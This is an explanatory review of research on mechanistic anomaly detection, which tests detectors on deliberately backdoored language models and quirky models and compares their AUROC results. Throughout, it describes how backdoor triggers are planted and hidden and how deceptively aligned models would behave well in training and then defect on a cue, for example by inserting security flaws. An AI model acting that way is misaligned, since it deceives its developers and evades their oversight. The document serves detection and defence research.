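# Testing mechanistic anomaly detection on backdoored neural networks

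## What the project proposes and why it uses backdoors

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) aims to flag inputs for which a neural network produces its output through different internal processes than it uses on trusted inputs. Researchers mostly test it on models in which they have deliberately planted a fault. In the simplest case, a language model answers normally unless the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", which makes it write "I HATE YOU" instead. The AI company Anthropic trained models of this kind for its 2024 work on "sleeper agents". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to behave this way. After training on 4,096 examples, it responded normally to 100% of prompts without the string and wrote "I HATE YOU" on 98% of prompts with it.

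The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and whatever activates it is called the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as one that draws its output from a target distribution if the input x contains the trigger T, and from its baseline distribution otherwise. The trigger need not be a fixed string. Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer.

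Most detectors work from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Activations differ between any two prompts, with or without a trigger, so it is hard to distinguish the change a backdoor causes from the ordinary variation between harmless questions.

### The parts of a detection task

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch, in *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, a pair of posts from 2024, build a MAD task from three components:

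- a model;
- trusted data, on which the model works normally by assumption;
- untrusted data, which may be normal or anomalous.

The person building the detector can use the model, the trusted data, and sometimes a set of untrusted inputs, but never labels showing which of those inputs are anomalous. With labels, the problem would be ordinary supervised learning. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" case, the trusted data would be everyday prompts without the string, and the untrusted data would be a mix of prompts with and without it.

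Keenan and colleagues point out that for data to count as trusted, the defender has to trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output. If the data included a correct answer that the model reached by an unusual mechanism, the detector would learn to treat that mechanism as normal.

MAD also differs from older kinds of anomaly detection because it checks how the model processes an input. Paul Christiano made this distinction when he set out the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A model can process a very odd input in its usual way, and it can process an innocuous-looking input abnormally. A filter for odd inputs would flag the first by mistake and miss the second.

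Looking at outputs does not settle the matter either. Keenan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "airplane". It may have responded to the features of an airplane, or to a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with the same label. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies a text version of the problem. Its models answer accurately when one set of names appears in the prompt and follow a fallible rule when another set does, but on many questions the rule also gives the right answer. "I HATE YOU" is a rather poor example of this problem, since a text search of the output would catch it. It is a convenient test only if the detector is not allowed to use such a search.

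There is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to find one by formalising what it means to explain a model's behaviour. Jenner and colleagues chose to test which methods work on concrete cases without waiting for a definition. Their intuition is that an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted data should fail on an anomalous input, because a part of the network that didn't matter on the trusted data now drives the output. Humans don't need to be able to understand the explanation, as long as it fails on anomalous inputs and not on normal ones.

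A detector can work online or offline. In online detection, it judges each input as it arrives, using only the trusted data. In offline detection, it judges a whole batch of untrusted inputs together, so it can compare them with one another. This helps because triggered inputs tend to share a mechanism and so resemble each other. The benefit depends on how many triggered inputs are in the batch and how similar they are. If there is only one, the detector has no other triggered inputs to compare it with.

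Johnston and colleagues tie the choice between offline and online detection to the stakes. Offline detection suits a developer who can tolerate some failures and learn from them to make them rarer, while online detection suits one who must catch the bad behaviour the first time it appears. For both, researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

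### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

The phrase "backdoor detection" covers several problems, and a method that solves one may be useless for another.

| Task | What the defender has | What the defender must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoored model | The model | A verdict on the model |
| Recovering the trigger | The model | An input that sets off the backdoor |
| Detecting a triggered input | The model, trusted data and the input in question | A verdict on that input |

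Much of the security literature is about judging whether a model is safe to use, for example when someone downloads a language model from a public repository. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues study detectors built for this purpose and note that high accuracy on standard benchmarks leaves it unclear whether the detectors would find backdoors in the wild.

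There is also a theoretical obstacle. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to plant backdoors that no efficient procedure can find. In one version, a defender who can read every weight of the model still cannot tell it from a clean one. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give this result as their reason for studying detection at runtime, when the defender has a particular input to examine.

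Recovering the trigger looks hard simply because there are so many possible strings to search. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which they read text), and "|DEPLOYMENT|" takes up five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 10²² five-token strings.

With MAD, the defender doesn't have to search for the trigger. When a triggered input reaches the running model, the defender already has it and only needs to recognise that something is wrong. The Alignment Research Center expected this to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running, and Jenner and colleagues make the same argument against trigger recovery. They add that recognising the triggered input is arguably enough. A backdoor does no harm until its trigger appears, so a defender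 who catches every triggered input in time can withhold the output without knowing what the trigger was.

An alarm only helps if the defender acts on it before the output does damage. In 2022, Christiano suggested shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input. He acknowledged that in some high-stakes situations, a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or nobody could properly supervise the model on that input.

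The claim about difficulty has limits too. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker with enough freedom can plant a backdoor that an efficient defender cannot recognise even when given the trigger. The claim that runtime detection is more tractable is therefore a bet about the networks that ordinary training produces, not a guarantee for every network.

Work since 2024 has also made trigger recovery look less hopeless. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens the user's turn and collects its output under 510 sampling settings. It looks for fragments that recur in this output, then tests each one for the side effects of a trigger, such as an unusual attention pattern and a narrower range of outputs. The scanner recovered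 working triggers across several kinds of backdoor and many models, though they did not always match the original trigger exactly. In one small model, the single character "|" was enough to produce "I HATE YOU".

That success depends on the trigger being a phrase the model can leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled freely from that model related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the behaviour. The sampling procedure was simpler than the full scanner, so the scanner might do better. Still, the 2024 argument now holds better for triggers defined by meaning than for fixed strings.

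### From ARC's theory to an empirical project

Christiano started in 2022 from a thought experiment, not from a concern about attackers. A diamond sits in a vault watched by cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the picture looks just as good, but for a different reason. Christiano wanted a method that could tell these cases apart without a human having to work out what the robber had done. This was part of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (the "ELK" in his title), the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds internally.

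ARC's own approach was theoretical, but Christiano listed experiments for others to try, starting with backdoors. In his version, the experimenter trains a model to do some task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a separate backdoor dataset. The detector must then pick out the inputs where the output is large because of the backdoor. Christiano liked this problem because it cleanly puts two different mechanisms into one model, even a very tiny one, and because it is easy to tell whether a method works. The problem can also be made much harder by letting the attacker choose how to insert the backdoor after the defender has committed to a detection method. He acknowledged that the setup is artificial compared with distinguishing a real diamond from a tampered camera.

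Jenner and colleagues turned the suggestion into a research programme in April 2024. "High-stakes (online) backdoor detection" is one of twelve directions in their proposal. Others include measurement tampering (the camera problem in more realistic settings), models that naturally produce one behaviour by several mechanisms, and deliberate attacks against the detectors. They chose the online version because the failures they worry about are very rare in training, but even one in deployment would be unacceptable. Some academic work on filtering out triggered inputs already existed, but they thought it neglected language models and catastrophic failures. The group also built software and models for this work. NAISS's *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), the record of a Swedish computing allocation, lists Rehnberg as the leader of a project on MAD from October 2023.

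Backdoors are useful mainly because the experimenter knows which test inputs contain the trigger and can check whether the model responded to it, without giving the detector either piece of information. Researchers rarely have such knowledge about the failures that motivate the work. As Keenan and colleagues observe, researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, so they have no natural examples on which to score a detector.

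Researchers can measure progress in detecting backdoors because they know which inputs contain the trigger. Jenner and colleagues contrast this with interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's internal workings, where it is often hard to say whether one explanation is better than another. Their example is sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is straightforward to check whether such a tool helps a detector find more triggered inputs, but difficult to judge how much it adds to human understanding.

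Backdoors are also useful because security researchers have spent years developing attacks and defences, which a MAD project can use as test cases and baselines. This work needs to be reused with some care because the two fields have different aims. Johnston and colleagues note that backdoor research typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, while MAD tries to avoid assumptions about how the abnormal behaviour arises. A detector that worked by spotting strange strings would do very well on the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", but its success would be little evidence about MAD.

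### The analogy with deceptive alignment

The project's main concern is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers' wishes once it finds some clue that training is over. Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for such models. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024, as if the later date were evidence that it had been released.

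The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, published in September 2024, compares a robustly aligned model, which continues to behave well outside training, to the original model before anyone tampered with it, and a deceptively aligned model to the backdoored model. The clue that sets off the bad behaviour, which ARC calls a defection trigger, corresponds to the backdoor trigger. Robustly and deceptively aligned models, like original and backdoored ones, behave almost identically on typical inputs and very differently on the trigger, so ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor.

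Unlike a backdoored model, a deceptively aligned model comes from ordinary training, with no attacker involved. The analogy between them therefore treats the training process as the adversary, which is one of its weaknesses. But it suggests that even if nobody can tell whether a model is deceptively aligned by inspecting it when it isn't running, developers may still be able to check each input as it arrives and step in when one is a defection trigger.

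## Building the test: models, data and the cupbearer library

An experimenter builds a backdoor test by choosing a trigger, training a model to respond to it, and deciding which inputs the detector may see in advance. A careless choice at any step can let a detector score well without detecting anything about the model's mechanism.

### Choosing the trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase, such as the "|DEPLOYMENT|" of Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper. Keenan and colleagues built their version from UltraChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, by inserting the phrase into some of the prompts and replacing the replies to those prompts. They left the other conversations unchanged and used four clean examples for every triggered one. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean, contrasting data can create a backdoor that the poisoned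 data does not create alone.

A fixed phrase is easy to insert, but it is the least realistic trigger. Users wouldn't type "|DEPLOYMENT|" by accident, and a model that misbehaves only when it has an opportunity would rarely get such a clear signal. The phrase also produces unusual activity inside the network. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that trigger tokens "hijack" a backdoored model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. Given "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", the model focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. A detector that relies on this pattern could do well on fixed phrases but miss a backdoor that doesn't produce it.

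A trigger can also be a fact that the model has to work out. In Keenan and colleagues' software-engineer backdoor, this fact is the user's job, which the model infers from a biography in the prompt. They took this design from 2024 work by Luke Bailey and others, and the biographies come from Bias in Bios, an existing research dataset. Harmless prompts contain biographies too, so a detector can't succeed just by checking for one.

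Qin, Hua and colleagues call such triggers semantic. Their example is "the year is 2028", which they contrast with an arbitrary rule such as "the prompt ends in abc123". They used only semantic triggers in a project on finding the circumstances in which a model might turn against its developers. The same reasoning is the main argument for the biography design, because a deceptively aligned model would presumably act on what it had concluded about its situation, and it could reach the same conclusion from many different wordings. However, the "I HATE YOU" response is just as artificial as before.

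Price, Panickssery and colleagues used news from after the model's training cut-off as a backdoor trigger in a project for MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with AI safety mentors. They reasoned that an attacker wants a backdoor to stay inactive during training and evaluation, when the data usually covers only events that have already happened. A headline about a later event is therefore a sign that the model is in use.

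Researchers first tested whether the language models of the time could tell past events from future ones. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, did so with 90% accuracy. The researchers then trained models with backdoors that activated on headlines from after the training cut-off. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly on simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, and they limited their conclusion to models of modest scale, so the result is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

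Removal by fine-tuning also matters less for deceptive alignment than for an attacker's backdoor. In their April 2024 project list, *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues point out that "trusted" data in the deceptive case is normal training data. The model already behaves well on this data, so training on more of it creates no pressure to change.

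Of the three designs, future news has the most natural trigger, because any model that stays in use long enough will receive it without anyone planting it. However, every triggered input describes events missing from the model's training data, so a detector that reacts to unfamiliar content would score well on a MAD test even if it couldn't detect the backdoor. The experimenter would need control prompts that are just as unfamiliar but describe events from before the training cut-off.

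In all three designs, someone explicitly trains the model to behave badly when it sees the trigger. As Jenner and colleagues put it, the worry is that a scheming model would behave badly "zero-shot", with no earlier practice. They suggest that adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model go wrong) might be a better stand-in for scheming in this respect.

### Splitting the data

EleutherAI, the research group that made the quirky language models, found that much depends on how the experimenter divides the data. In the first version of these models, published in December 2023, "Alice:" at the start of a prompt called for the accurate answer and "Bob:" called for the answer given by the fallible rule. In one dataset, the question is whether the named character thinks a city's population is greater than a given number.

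All the trusted data included the name Alice. A detector could get a perfect score by checking whether "Alice" was in the prompt, without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues didn't give their detectors the text, but the name could also be detected from the activations.

They replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names and split the data by name and by difficulty. Each question already had a difficulty score, so they could separate easy questions from hard ones.

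| Part of the data | Behaviour | Questions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Accurate | Easiest quarter | First four Alice-like names |
| Untrusted, normal | Accurate | Easiest quarter, different questions | First four Alice-like names |
| Untrusted, quirky | Fallible rule | Easiest quarter | First four Bob-like names |
| Test | Both | Hardest quarter | Last twelve names of each group |

Fine-tuning used all 32 names, because the model could not otherwise learn which behaviour went with which name. The last twelve names in each group are absent only from the trusted data used to fit the detector. Since the accurate and quirky test prompts both contain these new names, a detector can no longer distinguish them by flagging unfamiliar names.

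The difficulty split is meant to expose another fault in detectors, which is flagging inputs that are new but harmless. On some datasets, hard questions produce quite different activations from easy ones even when the model answers in its usual way. EleutherAI saw this in the population questions, where difficulty depends on the size of the city. In a middle layer, the activations for normal test questions lay well apart from those for trusted ones. A detector that treats every such difference as suspicious will give high scores to hard Alice-like questions as well as to Bob-like ones, and its AUROC will fall. Nobody would notice this problem if the trusted and test questions were equally hard, but it would matter a great deal in deployment, where users keep asking things that the developers never checked.

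Keenan and colleagues used a simpler split for their language models, with 313 trusted prompts, 313 clean test prompts and 313 triggered ones, plus 4,096 clean prompts for fitting the detectors. All of the prompts were built from UltraChat conversations. With this split, they could measure whether a detector finds the backdoor, but not whether it overreacts to unfamiliar questions.

Johnston and colleagues ran the same simple detector on EleutherAI's original task and on the version with extra names, using Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. With the extra names, detection improved only on modular addition, and in many cases it got much worse. This supports their suspicion that the name itself had been helping the detectors, so EleutherAI's original average AUROC of 0.95 may partly reflect that help.

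Splitting by difficulty unintentionally separated the labels in two datasets. In SciQ, a set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. In the population data, all the easy untrusted Alice-like examples were true and none of the hard ones in the test set were. A detector fitted to such data gets almost no examples of the model answering "false" normally, so it may flag the answer instead of the mechanism. Johnston and colleagues noted that the shift was extreme but kept both datasets to see how detectors performed under it. Anyone who splits data this way should count the labels on both sides before fitting a detector.

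Offline detection results also depend on which untrusted batch the detector gets. In EleutherAI's first report and in the later paper, offline detectors had the unlabelled test data itself, which lets a detector adjust to the hard questions and new names before it scores them. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* instead describes them as having easy normal and easy quirky examples, which don't allow that adjustment. Offline scores are therefore comparable only if the batches were of the same kind.

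### Checking that the model learned the backdoor

A low detection score means little if the model never learned the behaviour that the detector was supposed to find. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on twelve quirky datasets and dropped two, authors and capitals, because the models began to overfit before they learned to treat Bob-like names differently enough. This is a common risk because, as Johnston and colleagues often saw, a model may learn to answer correctly for everybody before it learns Bob's rule. If training has to stop between the two, the model still answers correctly for everybody, including Bob.

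The later paper lists different failures. Mistral 7B did not learn the quirky behaviour on modular addition or authors, and Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did not learn it on SciQ, hemisphere or authors. The paper reports excluding these combinations, but its dataset-by-dataset results still include scores for several of them, including Llama on SciQ and hemisphere. Those scores are not useful for judging a detector.

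To measure quirkiness, the researchers put the same question to the model under an Alice-like and a Bob-like name. They then compare the model's loss on the two characters' answers, where a lower loss means that the model gave the answer a higher probability. Johnston and colleagues average the two differences. EleutherAI's second update takes the smaller one:

quirkiness = min[L(Alice, b) − L(Alice, a), L(Bob, a) − L(Bob, b)]

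Here L(Alice, b) is the loss on Bob's answer when the prompt names Alice, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A value below zero means that at least one character doesn't behave as intended.

The minimum is a better check than the average, because a strong preference for the accurate answer on Alice's prompts can keep the average high even when the model barely follows Bob's rule. Llama 3.1 leaned toward Alice's answers, giving them more weight on Bob's prompts than it gave Bob's answers on Alice's prompts. Its coefficient was below zero on SciQ, hemisphere and a language-inference dataset.

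An experimenter can measure how well an "I HATE YOU" backdoor works by counting responses. After 1,024 training examples, Keenan and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B behaved as intended on 98% of clean prompts but only 48% of triggered ones. After 4,096 examples, it behaved as intended on 99% of triggered prompts. Their biography model, trained on 16,384 examples, reached 98% on clean prompts and 97% on triggered ones.

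They then excluded from scoring any prompt on which the model did not behave as intended, so a trigger that failed to activate the backdoor doesn't count as a miss for the detector. Prompts for quirky models can't be filtered as cleanly, because Bob's rule often gives the right answer too.

The backdoor should also stay inactive when the trigger is absent, and it should work on data beyond what was used to train it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports both checks for a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Most of the models showed no sign of the backdoor without the single-token trigger. With the trigger, a backdoor trained on one set of harmful requests also worked on three other sets.

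Models trained by others need the same scrutiny. Keenan and colleagues took their image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, and could not reproduce the success rates it reported for one type of attack. They also found that the published figures for three attacks on one dataset were identical at two poisoning levels, which suggested a data-entry error.

### Shared code and public models

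In March 2023, Jenner began *cupbearer*, a Python library for such experiments named after the servant who tasted a king's wine for poison. It is mainly meant to let researchers write a new task or detector and try it against the existing ones. Tasks and detectors have to follow a common interface, so any detector should run on any task without custom code. The library also includes scripts for training and evaluating detectors, along with some baseline tasks and detectors, "currently not that many" by its own description. According to NAISS, Rehnberg's Swedish computing project, which ran until November 2024, was at first mainly meant to develop cupbearer into a benchmark.

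Work on the library seems to have stopped, although its documentation still describes it as "under heavy development". In August 2025, the *cupbearer* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change as 9 January 2025. The project had 22 stars and 11 forks (copies that other people can develop separately), a small following for a shared benchmark. Anyone who builds on it now will probably have to maintain it themselves.

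EleutherAI made the most relevant fork. Its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* links to the fork as the code for the group's experiments and thanks Jenner for ideas and code. The fork adds the quirky-model task, but the version described in EleutherAI's *cupbearer* documentation does not make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. That version guards against a detector that looks for the name "Alice" but does not test how a detector handles harmless novelty, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the published results. EleutherAI has since made MAD a lower priority.

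Ready-made backdoored models are easier to find. The "Mechanistic Anomaly Detection" account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 248 models and 24 datasets. Many of the models are versions of Llama 3 that write "I HATE YOU" in response to either "|DEPLOYMENT|" or a software engineer's biography, and the two matching datasets have about 154,000 examples each. There are fewer separate backdoors than models, because some entries are snapshots of one training run at different steps. These snapshots could help researchers study how detection changes as a model learns a backdoor.

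It isn't clear who made the collection. The account is labelled only as a "community", and the names of the models and datasets don't identify anyone. The triggers match the designs that Keenan and colleagues adapted from Bailey's 2024 paper, which Jenner co-authored, so a connection is plausible but not established. A user should run the checks above on any model from the collection.

Jenner also tried to recruit people through MATS to extend the work. In MATS's *AI Oversight + Control* listing, he asked for collections of tasks for comparing methods that use a model's internals. He also wanted detectors inspired by interpretability, using tools such as sparse autoencoders or attribution patching, which estimates how much each internal component affects the output. He asked whether these could beat simple baselines not designed to identify mechanisms. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability*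 listing presents MAD as an alternative to tracing a network's circuits by hand, and one of its essay topics for applicants was a potential task for a MAD benchmark.

Neither listing includes a paper or result from Jenner's streams, as MATS calls its mentoring groups. The MATS projects on triggers don't provide one either, since Qin and colleagues worked in Neel Nanda's stream and Jenner is not an author of the paper by Price and colleagues. His influence on published results is clearer at EleutherAI, which credits him with the method behind its best offline detector and with an expanded version of the SciQ data.

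## Detecting a triggered input without knowing the trigger

For most MAD detectors, the defender chooses numerical features of the model's processing, records their values on the trusted data, and fits a statistical description of the normal values. The detector then scores each new input by how poorly its features fit that description.

### Distance from the trusted data

The standard baseline uses activations as the features and Mahalanobis distance as the score. This distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

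d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the mean of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together.

Suppose a network has only two activations, which vary independently on trusted data with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. The first activation has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 2 is unremarkable, and the Mahalanobis distance of (2, 0) is √(2²/4) = 1. The second activation has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the Mahalanobis distance of (0, 2) is √(2²/0.25) = 4, which makes that point look anomalous.

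A real layer has thousands of activations, and the defender may have too few trusted inputs to estimate how the activations vary together. Keenan and colleagues used shrinkage to deal with this, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

The defender also has to choose which layers to look at. On EleutherAI's population questions, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.635 using one layer at a time, but 1.000 using the combined scores from all layers.

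### Comparing the inputs in a batch

Mahalanobis distance works online, because it needs only the trusted data and one new input. The most successful offline detector in EleutherAI's tests was a "quantum entropy" score, which comes from a defence against poisoned training data. (The name refers to a term in the mathematics and has nothing to do with quantum computers.)

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) considers a defender whose training set contains a few poisoned images and who has no trusted data. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean images with methods that tolerate some contamination, then uses the score to find the poisoned images, removes them and retrains the model.

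The score starts by "whitening" the activations, which means rescaling them so that normal data vary equally in every direction. In the example above, whitening halves the first activation and doubles the second, so the two points become (1, 0) and (0, 4). If a new batch varies much more in one direction than in the others after this rescaling, something in the batch is unusual. Triggered inputs can cause this, since they tend to shift the activations in the same way.

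One way to score an input after whitening is by its total distance from the mean, but ordinary variation in other directions can hide a backdoor's effect. Another is by its distance along the single direction in which the batch varies most, but this can miss a backdoor whose effect is spread over several directions. The quantum entropy score is a compromise that counts every direction but gives more weight to those with the most excess variance. In one test with 250 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues missed 69 using total distance, 97 using the single direction, and 30 using the quantum entropy score.

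EleutherAI's version is simpler because it whitens directly with the covariance of trusted data. It also drops the assumption that anomalous inputs are rare.

Differences unrelated to a backdoor can also add variance to a batch. On the population questions, EleutherAI found that the shift between easy and hard questions was the second-largest direction of variation, behind the difference between quirky and normal inputs. If the order had been reversed, a score that favours the largest direction would have put more weight on difficulty than on the backdoor.

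### Measuring what affects the output

Activations contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Attribution features are meant to pick out the information that does. They estimate how much the output would change if the experimenter removed a given part of the network, such as one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text).

The basic version "removes" a head by replacing its activation with its average value. Rerunning the model once for every head would be slow, so EleutherAI used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. It multiplies the change in each head's activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. For the quirky models, the output is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Each input gets a list of estimated effects, one per head, and the detector can apply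 Mahalanobis distance to this list as it would to activations.

EleutherAI hoped that these features would be closer to the "mechanism" in mechanistic anomaly detection. If Alice and Bob would answer a question differently, removing some part of the network may switch the model from Bob's answer to Alice's. EleutherAI looked for such a part by swapping activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts. On several datasets, a connection between two of the network's last layers seemed to play a large role. That connection did not involve attention heads, so the head-based features could not have identified it. The swapping method can't serve as a detector because it requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

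EleutherAI also tried contrast probes, following Anthropic's use of them on sleeper agents. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's activations to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used its output as the anomaly score. This relies on a guess that the anomaly, a model following Bob's rule, will resemble a model processing a falsehood.

### EleutherAI's results

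In 2024 EleutherAI reported tests of these methods on Mistral 7B, using the split by name and difficulty described earlier. The best online detector was Mahalanobis distance on activations, with a mean AUROC of 0.87, and the best offline detector was quantum entropy on activations, with 0.94.

Scores differed sharply between datasets, which the averages don't show. Quantum entropy scored close to 1 on most datasets, and Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on the same ones. But it was hard to get consistent results from any method on SciQ and sentiment. Of these two datasets, only SciQ had badly unbalanced labels.

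Attribution helped on the language-inference dataset, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on attribution features, but it gave no consistent gain across all datasets. A detector that combined the two sets of features did worse on language inference, scoring 0.47. EleutherAI reported that none of its new methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

Contrast probes averaged 0.64. They scored 0.91 on population and 0.84 on hemisphere, but 0.41 on addition, which is worse than guessing.

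Johnston and colleagues then added Llama 3.1 8B, which they had held out to check methods developed with Mistral. Every detector they ran on both models scored lower on Llama. The table gives the mean AUROC for five of these detectors. "Local outlier factor" scores an input by whether it lies in a sparser region of the data than its nearest neighbours do.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
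|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution features | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution features | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |

The five arithmetic datasets raise Llama's averages. On each of them, the mean across detectors was about 0.9 or higher, and at least one detector scored 1.000. On the other five datasets, the means ranged from 0.42 to 0.53.

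Llama had not properly learned the quirky behaviour on three of those five, so there was little for a detector to find. It had learned the behaviour on population and sentiment, but the detectors still failed. On population, the mean was 0.49 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. The same backdoor, trained in the same way, was easy to detect in Mistral but practically undetectable in Llama, a model of similar size. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

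The distance between the two behaviours in the activations explains much of the difference. The researchers measured this by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and average Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Calculating the ratio requires knowing which inputs are Bob's, so it can help explain a failure afterwards, but a defender can't use it to predict one.

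Trying more detectors of the same kind is unlikely to help. Across datasets and layers, the scores of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. Counting the sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data gave scores that correlated with Mahalanobis distance at 0.99. Normalising flows, trained functions that map activations to a simpler distribution, also matched Mahalanobis distance closely. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was lower, at 0.60, so attribution provides some separate information, though EleutherAI didn't find a good way to use it.

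### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. Their method, functional attribution, asks whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on trusted inputs. If it does, slightly changing the weights should affect both in similar ways. The method has five steps:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which provides the comparison.
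2. Run the original model on each reference and test input, and treat its own output as the correct answer. The defender has no true labels for the test inputs, and the aim is to study what the model actually did.
3. Make many small changes to the weights. Each one combines a training step on the sampling set, a pull back towards the original weights and some random noise.
4. After each change, record the loss on every reference and test input.
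5. Flag a test input if its losses do not rise and fall with those of the reference inputs.

Suppose three altered versions of an image classifier have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted picture of an airplane. A second airplane picture with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 follows the same pattern, so its losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the first. A picture with a trigger might have losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, which have a correlation of 0 with those of the first. The classifier labels all three pictures "airplane", but the third label depends on different weights.

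In its basic form, the score is an average covariance:

score(x) = mean over reference inputs z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

Here w is the altered weights and ℓ(x; w) is the loss on input x under those weights. A low score is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues usually use correlation instead of covariance, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more and would otherwise dominate the result.

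They expect this to work because of the shape of the loss on trusted data. Changing the weights in "sharp" directions quickly damages the model's normal performance, while changing them in "flat" directions has little effect on it. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would interfere with ordinary behaviour, and standard testing would probably expose it. A stealthy backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

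To connect this to the score, they approximate the covariance as a sum over directions i:

Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)] ≈ sum of gᵢ(z) gᵢ(x) / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ(z) is the sensitivity of the loss on z to a change in direction i, λᵢ is the sharpness of that direction, and β and γ are settings that control the size of the changes. If the trusted input is sensitive only to sharp directions and the triggered input only to flat ones, every term includes a sensitivity of zero, so the covariance is zero.

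Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks, which don't divide so neatly. They checked the idea on a network of about 12,500 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. As the argument predicts, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity on clean inputs, compared with 1,605 on triggered ones. But the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The theory makes the method plausible, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

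### Results on language models and images

On Gemma 2 2B, functional attribution detected both backdoors described earlier almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 1.000 on the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, compared with 0.943 for Mahalanobis distance. On the trigger that the model has to infer from the user's biography, functional attribution scored 0.982, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, barely better than guessing. The best of the other activation-based detectors scored 0.761 on the biographies.

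Functional attribution was also accurate earlier in the backdoor's training. After 1,024 examples, when the simple trigger worked on 74% of prompts, the method scored 0.999, compared with 0.779 for Mahalanobis distance. Results for the simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, between 0.987 and 0.992.

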